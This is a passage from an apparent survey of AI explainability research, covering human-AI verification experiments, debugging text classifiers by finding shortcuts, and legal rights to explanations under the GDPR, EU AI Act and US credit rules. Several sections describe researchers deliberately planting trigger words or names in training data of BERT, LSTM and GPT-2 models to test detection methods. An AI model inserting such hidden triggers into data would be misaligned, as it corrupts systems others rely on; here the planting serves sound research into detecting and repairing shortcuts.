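When people saw the evidence for both labels on low-confidence predictions, they agreed with those predictions less often. They still had to work out the right answer, though, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

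### Explanations compared with the original text

A person checking a model's answer could read the evidence instead of the model's explanation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two with 80 people, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 factual claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to check. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read ten Wikipedia paragraphs on each claim and gave a verdict with a short explanation. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

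On average, people who read the explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for people who read the paragraphs and 59% for people who saw only the claim. Reading the explanations was also faster, at one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the paragraphs. The results differ considerably depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What people saw | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
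|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People judged less accurately with a wrong explanation than with no help. Arguments for both sides fixed most of this problem but made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. If people's behaviour stayed the same, a single explanation would give higher overall accuracy than two-sided arguments whenever the model was right more than 60% of the time. Two-sided arguments could still be better where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

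A more recent experiment also supports showing people the original text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract details, such as the main finding, from articles about threatened animals. They deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong and asked people to find the errors. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs worked faster than people who had the whole article, and judged the answers about as accurately. People who saw a model's explanation were also fast but missed more errors. This was a harsh test of explanations because the team had told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. Even so, it sometimes gave reasons against a false answer.

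Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effects of explanations and links to sources separately. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Adding an explanation raised agreement with the assistant's right answers from 67% to 78%, and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Adding links instead raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%. Averaged over the assistant's right and wrong answers, participants' accuracy was 44.5% without explanations or links, 47.7% with explanations alone and 52.6% with links alone.

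The links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When the assistant was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they had links but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of the sources that language models cite.

### Showing people the chain of thought

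In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps people judge its answers. They used science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

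| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This does not support their conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Showing an argument for the answer comes closer to having that effect. However, each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, including the paper's main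 positive result, a seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. People rated the full chain of thought helpful in 56.5% of cases and the one-sided argument in 83%, although they judged answers slightly better with the full chain of thought. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they did not, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a similar result from a 2026 experiment with 80 people, who found a rewritten chain of thought more useful and easier to use than the standard kind but did not judge answers significantly better with it.

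*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations had a larger effect on people's responses to right advice than to wrong advice, when the advice came from a model using more than one kind of input. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The paper cautions that this does not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The margin of error is wide enough that explanations may have raised acceptance of wrong advice just as much.

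People can only reject a chain of thought for faults they notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted faults in chains of thought about moral situations, each presented with a picture and a text. Each of 800 people read one chain and said whether it contained an error. They reported one in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step or premise. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the model. Because omissions were the hardest fault to spot, it is risky to rely on recruiters to notice that an explanation leaves out "women's".

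### The verification argument

Fok and Weld argue that explanations often fail because they improve decisions only to the extent that they help a person verify the model's answer, and verifying must take less work than doing the task from scratch. In their standard example, finding a way out of a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it goes through a wall. A person can therefore accept the model's correct solutions quickly and spend time only on the mazes it got wrong.

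Highlighted text helps people judge some predictions but not others. If a model answers where Albert Einstein was born, a reader can check the answer against a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia. But if a model predicts whether a film review is positive, it may highlight praise for the special effects when the review ends by calling the film terrible. Even if the highlights faithfully show what influenced the model, the reader still has to read the whole review to judge the prediction.

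An explanation can also reveal an obviously bad reason, as with the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps with a single decision. Explanations of wrong answers are often plausible, and an answer can be right even if the reason for it is bad. A person who rejects the reason still has to do the task, so the explanation saves no time.

They conclude that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A recruiter can check a quoted line of an application whether or not the model used it. This seems right if the recruiter only wants to know whether a recommendation is correct. But an employer who has to tell an applicant why the software rejected her still needs the real reasons.

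Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five tasks where they judged that explanations let people verify the prediction, the person and model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three it did, but it did just as well when the person saw only the model's recommendation and confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the tasks when the results were already known, which weakens this evidence. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues had listed it among those where the model alone did better.

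### When explanations did reduce over-reliance

Better evidence comes from experiments that varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 people, who had to choose the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people it also highlighted a path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

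The highlighted path made no measurable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. A written list of the same moves ("left, up, right") took a lot of effort to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice, which people make when checking takes too much effort for what they stand to gain.

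This makes long chains of thought look unpromising as a checking tool. According to *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers found DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning more mentally demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards. Most texts also lack errors as obvious as a path through a wall, and the nearest equivalent is a contradiction. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent. Contradictions help only as long as the model's mistakes produce ones that a reader can see.

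Sun also describes reducing over-reliance by making people consider the evidence for themselves or by showing them how certain the model is. Such measures can simply make people more suspicious of everything. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three interventions, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertainty, with 400 people. Over-reliance fell, but appropriate reliance generally did not improve.

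### A driving licence and a good employee

Suppose the software reports that an applicant has a driving licence and quotes the line that mentions it. The recruiter can find the line in seconds instead of reading four pages, so this explanation passes Fok and Weld's test. But if the software reports that the application mentions no licence, no quotation can prove it, and the recruiter has to read everything. Similarly, a path through a wall in a maze does not show that there is no other way out.

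Now suppose the software predicts that the applicant will be good at the job. No line in the application can verify this, because her performance will depend partly on future circumstances, such as who her manager is.

The closest evidence concerns other predictions about people. Eight of the tasks in Fok and Weld's table involved income, lending, pretrial detention or reoffending, and explanations did not help people and models together beat both people alone and models alone in any of them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model on predictions from census data and data about students. People followed the predictions more often when a neutral explanation accompanied them. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase this further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

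The employer could still use explanations for the parts of a prediction that a recruiter can check. Quoted lines could show that the applicant has led a team and used Python, but not how much either matters. The recruiter would learn more about that from the model's record with earlier applicants than from its explanations, although the record will be incomplete because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

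## Debugging: finding and fixing a model's weaknesses

A recruiter judges one prediction at a time, but a developer wants to know where a model goes wrong across thousands of applications, including future ones. A weakness is either a pattern of errors, such as low scores for most applicants who trained abroad, or a reliance on something that will stop predicting the label when the data changes. Such a reliance may cause no errors on the developer's existing data, so accuracy figures may not reveal it.

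Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, count both as bugs. They also use "debugging" to include fixing an error, whereas some researchers use the word only for finding its cause.

### Shortcuts, wrong labels and missing knowledge

If the model's score for an applicant disagrees with the recruiters' decision, the model may have learned a shortcut. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) mention that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, learned one when it was trained on film reviews. When a review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT largely ignored the rest of the text. In the job model, the −0.6 for "softball" is a shortcut if the few past applicants who played softball happened to be weak.

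Alternatively, the label may be wrong. If a recruiter clicked "reject" by mistake, the model's high score counts as an error even though it was right. The model may also lack knowledge. It has no number for "driving licence" or for a programming language newer than its training data.

A faithful explanation can help to tell these cases apart. A shortcut appears as a large score for an irrelevant word, and missing knowledge as a score near zero for a relevant one. If the label is wrong, the explanation may look sensible. Depending on the cause, the developer has to weaken the link between "softball" and rejection, collect applications that mention the missing skill, or correct the label.

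Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone which words are irrelevant, because that depends on the job. The word "softball" is good evidence in an application to coach a softball team, but a shortcut when the job is programming.

### The debugging loop

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair language software, and described a three-step loop in which people look at explanations, they give feedback, and the developer uses the feedback to change the model. Their main example is a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the inventors of LIME, with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. The posts contained accidental clues. For example, contributors to one group used certain punctuation marks more often, so the classifier could recognise the group without learning about its topic. Crowd workers saw LIME's explanations of ten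 predictions and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The classifier did better on other text after each of three rounds.

In this loop, people's opinions of an explanation go straight into the model. A more careful version also tests whether the explanation was right. In the job example it might go like this:

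1. The developer explains 2,000 predictions. "Managed" turns out to be the word that most often raises the score.
2. She reads the sentences that contain it, and notices that many of these applicants "managed to" do something and supervised nobody.
3. She changes "I managed to finish my degree" to "I finished my degree", which means almost the same. The chance of an invitation falls from 71% to 43%, so the model does use the word in this sentence.
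4. She repairs the model. Setting the number for "managed" to zero would hurt applicants who really have managed a team, so she gives "managed to" a number of its own and trains the model again.
5. She tests the new model on applications that played no part in the earlier steps.

The third step is needed in a neural network because the explanation can be wrong, which is impossible in a model that adds up five numbers. The last step guards against repairs that work only on the examples that prompted them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that improvements to individual predictions can together make the model worse overall.

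They also found that people are unreliable at fixing models. Their feedback tends to focus on the few words that surprise them most, and people without training are bad at saying how large a word's score should be.

The studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed were mostly easy cases. Many involved obvious clues that a developer could have removed by deleting punctuation and names before training. All 15 were in English, and only two used pretrained language models such as BERT. Feedback helped little when the model was already reasonably good. By 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen the approach in wide use outside research.

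### Planting shortcuts to test explanations

Developers usually don't know what a neural network has learned, so they can't check whether an explanation reveals it. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts themselves. They made up words that occurred nowhere in the data, inserted them into copies of real film reviews and online comments, and labelled the copies according to these words alone. The copies made the training data 20% larger.

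They then confirmed that a network trained on the mixed data was right almost every time on new texts with planted words, while a network trained on only the original data did no better than guessing on the same texts. The planted words must therefore have produced the first network's predictions, and a faithful explanation should rank them at the top.

Some shortcuts were single words, some were words that counted only if another planted word was present, and some were pairs of words whose order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of top-ranked places that planted words filled. If only one word of a two-word shortcut is among the two highest-ranked words, precision is 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over nine combinations of data and shortcut, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

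| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients (averages gradients between a neutral text and the real one) | 0.71–1.00 | 0.47–0.99 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.66–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

The size of the gradient is a poor justification because it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. But a developer looking for shortcuts mainly needs to know which words to investigate, and gradient size was the best of these methods for finding shortcuts in BERT. It did much worse on the LSTM, so developers can't choose a method by its reputation. The safest way for them to use this experiment is to repeat it on their own model, planting the kind of shortcut they fear and seeing which method finds it.

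Without such a test, a developer may not know which method to trust. Bastings and colleagues show four explanations of the same prediction for one film review. One gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle.

These results come from one training run per network. The planted words determined the label every time, which is unrealistic, and both kinds of network are far smaller than today's language models.

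### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies developers who, unlike someone who has planted a word, do not know what to look for. Its experiments used images. In one, networks estimated a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand, and the researchers had added a hospital's tag to every training image from the youngest group. Feature attributions highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it, but otherwise gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the network. They also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in networks that did not use it.

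Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge networks that recognised dog breeds. Some people received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network for use. These are the median ratings for a network that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Without warning | With warning |
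|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for users who had not been warned. This is slightly too harsh, because all three lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave a sound network a 3. The only group to reject the faulty network had both a warning and a method that requires the user to name the suspected concept in advance.

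The same problem arises with text, because a developer cannot learn how the model treats "softball" from explanations of applications that don't mention it. Suppose one application in 200 contains the word. A developer who reads 20 randomly chosen explanations has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. With 500 explanations the chance is 92%, but she still has to notice one odd word among thousands of ordinary ones.

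*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect them. More recent work has changed the task. Some researchers look for the parts of a network that process shortcuts, and others use a language model to list possible shortcuts.

### Actor names in film reviews

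In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut meant to be closer to real ones. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to label film reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, one chosen actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. These actors appeared in just 0.3% or so of the training reviews.

GPT-2 labelled 84% of positive reviews correctly with their original actors, but only 54% when the "bad" actor's name replaced the original. For negative reviews, inserting the "good" actor's name lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model mislabelled every review with a misleading name. Even an imperfect link between name and label lowered accuracy, which fell by 4 points in a version with fewer planted names where a fifth of an actor's reviews had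 the opposite label.

To find out how a name changes the label, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on two copies of a review, one with the "bad" actor and one with a random name of the same length. They copied one component's internal values at a time from one run into the other and measured how the output changed. Most of the effect went through a few attention heads, which are parts of the network that move information between words, in the last layers. These heads detected the name and shifted the output towards a label regardless of the rest of the review.

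The team then put a random name in the text and transferred only the "bad" actor's signal along this route. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83% to 72%, whereas it fell to 64% when the text contained the "bad" actor's name. The route therefore accounts for a little over half of the effect, and the rest must come from elsewhere in the network.

Head-based token attribution turns this finding into a method of explanation. It first selects the heads whose output favours one label strongly. Each word *i* then gets the score

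score(*i*) = Σ A(*h*, *i*) × D(*h*, *i*),

where the sum runs over the selected heads. A(*h*, *i*) is the share of head *h*'s attention that goes to the word when the model is about to answer. D(*h*, *i*) is how far the head would shift the balance between the two labels if it passed on that word alone. If a head gives a name 60% of its attention and the name would shift the balance by −3, the head adds −1.8 to the name's score. A word with 5% of the attention and a shift of −1 gets only −0.05.

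Eshuijs and colleagues compared head-based attribution with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews. Each review had two versions, one with the "bad" actor's name and one with a random name. Head-based attribution and LIME ranked the "bad" actor's name above random names about equally often, and both did better than integrated gradients. Head-based attribution left a wider gap between the scores, so a developer could set a cut-off more easily. It also needed only one run of the model per review, whereas LIME needed 3,000, which matters when explaining thousands of predictions.

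But the comparison was easier than real debugging, because the researchers already knew to compare the names. The method may also mislead when a model properly uses the whole sentence, because information from many words can collect at the final full stop, which would then receive the high score.

Unlike LIME, the method also identifies which part of the model to repair. When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the selected heads, the average loss of accuracy from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. Nearly all the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the "good" actor, where accuracy was still 11 points lower than with the original name. In other models, the remaining heads may compensate for those that a developer switches off.

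### "Never": correlation in the data and use by the model

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have language models propose the suspicious patterns. They tested their system mainly on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. A model has to classify each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The word "never" is more common in contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 for it, although their detailed results give this figure for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never", "no" and "didn't".

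An odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without a pattern. The reported figures imply that out of 300 sentence pairs, 100 with each label, about 32 contradictions and 28 other pairs have a negation word in the second sentence. The odds of a contradiction are therefore 32 to 28 with a negation word and 68 to 172 without one, which gives an odds ratio of nearly three.

This fact about the data does not show that a model trained on it uses negation words as a shortcut. Even a model that understood every sentence would predict contradiction more often for pairs with "never", because those pairs are more often contradictions.

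To separate the two, UNMASK first has GPT-4o read batches of examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. UNMASK then checked which of these correlated with a particular label, first in one part of a sample of 5,000 pairs and again in the rest, and kept ten.

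The next stages concern the trained model. UNMASK looks at pairs that contain the pattern but have a different label, such as "The shop is open on Sundays" and "The shop never sells stamps", a pair labeled neutral. A model that relies on negation words will label too many of these pairs as contradictions.

Finally, GPT-4o edits the pattern out without changing how the sentences relate. Given "The shop opens every day", for example, the second sentence "The shop never opens on Sundays" could become "The shop stays closed on Sundays". The sentences still contradict each other, but the negation word is gone. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop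 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training. Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Four of the ten patterns show why the odds ratio is a poor guide.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average fall for BERT (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common (entailment) | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | used | used |
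| Negation word in second sentence (contradiction) | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | used | used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in first, "no" or "none" in second (contradiction) | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | used | no sign of use |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in first, "never", "none" or "no" in second (contradiction) | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | not shown | not shown |

So both models use negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last pattern as proof that a model need not use a strong correlation in its data, but this evidence is weak. BERT's average fall was about as large as for negation words, and with only 27 pairs the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The pattern with "no" or "none" is better evidence, because the same correlation was in both models' training data and only BERT showed signs of using it.

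The editing has flaws too. A human reviewer checked 50 edited pairs from MNLI and found that five no longer clearly had the original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edits weakened a real contradiction and the model rightly lowered the probability of contradiction by 50 points on each, those edits alone would produce an average fall of 5 points. An edit can also remove several patterns at once, so the fall can overstate the effect of any one pattern. The conclusion about negation words probably still holds, since both models also predicted contradiction too often for pairs that contained negation words but were not contradictions.

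UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two collections of film reviews, mostly lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb". None of the patterns it could test passed. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this as a success, because the task is about such words. But an edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to leave or add other negative words. The result shows that the model doesn't need the word, but the model may still use it whenever it is present.

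The same lines of code can sort all the training data by pattern and label, so a developer can repair the model by giving more weight to rare combinations, such as neutral pairs with negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava combined this reweighting with a small model that takes only the patterns as input and is trained alongside BERT, so BERT gains less from learning them. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which counting shared words gives the wrong answer half the time, BERT's accuracy rose from 52% to 65%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points.

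Much of this gain does not depend on the language model's suggestions. With a slightly simpler repair, BERT reached 64% on HANS using UNMASK's patterns and 60% using a plain count of which single words go with which label. This comparison is rough because the word-count result comes from a single training run. UNMASK's patterns helped more on online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, where they raised BERT's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst from 59% to 72%. The best simpler method of finding patterns reached 68%.

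UNMASK costs less than ten dollars for a full run on MNLI. Its main limit is that it can only find patterns that a person or model can write as code. It can find "the second sentence is much longer than the first", but not a sarcastic tone.

### Testing behaviour alone

HANS is an example of behavioural testing, in which people write inputs with known answers and count the model's mistakes, without asking for an explanation. For example, "The recruiter thanked the manager" does not imply "The manager thanked the recruiter", although the sentences share every word. Before the repair, BERT correctly classified only 10% of non-entailed pairs of this general kind, and 1% and 5% of two related kinds. After UNMASK's best repair, the figures were 55%, 19% and 35%. Although its overall score was 65%, the repaired model still got most of the non-entailed pairs wrong in two of the three kinds.

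A developer can trust these figures without trusting any explanation, which is a strong reason to use behavioural tests for the last step of the loop. The tests are less helpful at the beginning, because they have the same trouble with unsuspected faults as the explanations in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could write HANS because they already suspected that models count shared words. Behavioural tests also don't identify the cause of a fault. If applications from one university get low scores, the model may be reacting to the university's name, unfamiliar degree titles or the way its careers office teaches students to write. The developer has to change these one at a time to find out.

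UNMASK is closer to behavioural testing than to feature attribution, since it measures only how the output changes when the text is edited. Even if a language model can suggest what to test and edits can test it, explanations can still help a developer by suggesting faults that nobody has described. They can also identify the part of the model to change, as they did with the actor names.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that starts from the model's errors. The paper demonstrates it on a version of BERT that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features, too many to read through, so SAEfarer ranks them by how the model performs on the articles that activate them. A developer can ask, for instance, which features are most often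 active when the model mistakes a technology article for a business one. She then reads the passages that activate a feature and works out what they have in common, without having to name the pattern beforehand.

There is little evidence that this works. Five PhD students tried SAEfarer for half an hour each and gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good", but Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure whether the students found real faults. Some students saw features with high error rates but could not tell from the short passages whether the model or the label was wrong. Others doubted the quality of the features themselves. The ranking shows only that a feature and an error occur together. A developer would still have to edit the articles or switch the feature off to learn whether the feature causes the error.

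Lindsey and colleagues took that further step in 2025 with a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the same study that traced how it adds numbers, they examined why it sometimes makes up facts about people. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable copy made of features, followed how the features raised or lowered one another, and then changed some of them in the real model. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model declined to answer when asked which sport an unknown person called Michael Batkin played. When the researchers strengthened the features for familiar names, it answered that he played chess.

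This suggests that, without any interference, the fault arises when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact. Training the model on more facts would help with some names, but the tracing also suggests making the refusal depend on whether the model knows the fact, not on whether it recognises the name. A behavioural test would have revealed the false answers but not this distinction. However, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

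## What the law requires: reasons for decisions and no unlawful discrimination

An employer that has debugged its model can still break the law by discriminating or by failing to give a rejected applicant reasons when it owes them. Complying with one requirement does not ensure compliance with the other.

Suppose the employer invites only applicants to whom the model gives at least a 60% chance, so it rejects the woman with 55%. The employer sends her the four words and their numbers, including the −0.9 for "women's". These reasons are accurate, and they are evidence of sex discrimination. Now suppose a bank refuses every borrower with a credit score below 600. The score does not use sex or race, and borrowers from every group pass equally often. The bank tells the people it refuses only that their score was too low. It has not discriminated, but it has broken the US rule on giving reasons.

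### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Its preamble mentions recruiting without human intervention and automatically refusing online credit applications. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

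Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble, which is not binding by itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does amount to such a right.

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had found that she could not be relied on to pay. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but an Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not explain her score. The Vienna court that later had to enforce the decision noticed that the information she received showed her credit standing as very good, although the real assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10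 a month. The explanation was unfaithful, and she could discover this only because it so clearly contradicted the refusal.

The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, not just plausibility. But the explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and the Court ruled that neither handing over a complex formula nor describing every step of the calculation would meet that standard. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores covering a full year, material that would be more useful to an auditor than to her.

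The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests a simpler option, which is to give people a counterfactual. A company could tell them how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The employer could tell the applicant that without the word "women's" she would have had a 75% chance and an invitation. It could also choose a counterfactual that is more comfortable for itself, such as that she would have been invited if she had known a second programming language. That would be true as well, but it would not tell her how the model had used her data, which is what the Court requires.

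Dun & Bradstreet had refused to say more because it regarded its method as a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would compromise such a secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. The company may still be allowed to keep part of its method secret.

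These rights apply only to automated decisions, so an employer might hope to avoid them by having a recruiter approve each score. But in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when it decides. A recruiter who confirms nearly every recommendation therefore gives the employer little protection. If the recruiter really reconsiders the applications, the decisions probably fall outside Article 22.

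### Article 86 and its odd start date

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies to significant adverse decisions based on the output of a "high-risk" system from a list in the Act, which includes systems for hiring and credit scoring. The person affected can demand that whoever used the system explain its role and "the main elements of the decision taken", even if a person, such as a recruiter, made the decision with the system's help.

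A rejected applicant probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027, although a lawyer could argue from the dates alone that she can use it now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules shortly before they were due to apply. It left Article 86's general start date of 2 August 2026 in place, but postponed to 2 December 2027 the section that classifies the listed systems as high-risk. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, it has little to apply to until then.

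Some applicants may have to wait much longer. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the start date only if their design later changes significantly. Taken literally, an employer could install its model in November 2027, make no significant changes to the design, and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The GDPR continues to apply to all of these systems.

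### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B expressly excludes the statement that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, which is what the bank in the earlier example wrote.

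The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to defining faithfulness. A lender that uses a scoring system may give as reasons only factors that the system actually scored, and may not leave out a principal one. It must name a principal factor even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with repaying a loan; the commentary's example is the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

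It also describes how to choose the reasons. One accepted method compares an applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Suppose the job model scored loan applications instead. "Women's" lowers the applicant's score by 0.9, but it lowers the scores of people who just passed by only 0.1 on average, because few of them use the word. Her shortfall is 0.8. If "softball" also lowers their scores by 0.1 on average, her shortfall there is 0.5. She scores above their average on "managed" and "Python". The lender's letter would have to give "women's" as the main reason, and the applicant could take the letter to a lawyer.

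This is feature attribution used for a legal purpose, and it shares the usual weakness that the result depends on the comparison. The commentary also allows lenders to compare an applicant with the average of all applicants, which may produce a different list of reasons. A lender that uses a neural network must also show that its attribution method is faithful, and its letter must be accurate even if that is difficult to show.

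### Colorado and California from January 2027

No general federal law gives rejected job applicants the same right to reasons. Two states will give them part of that right from 1 January 2027.

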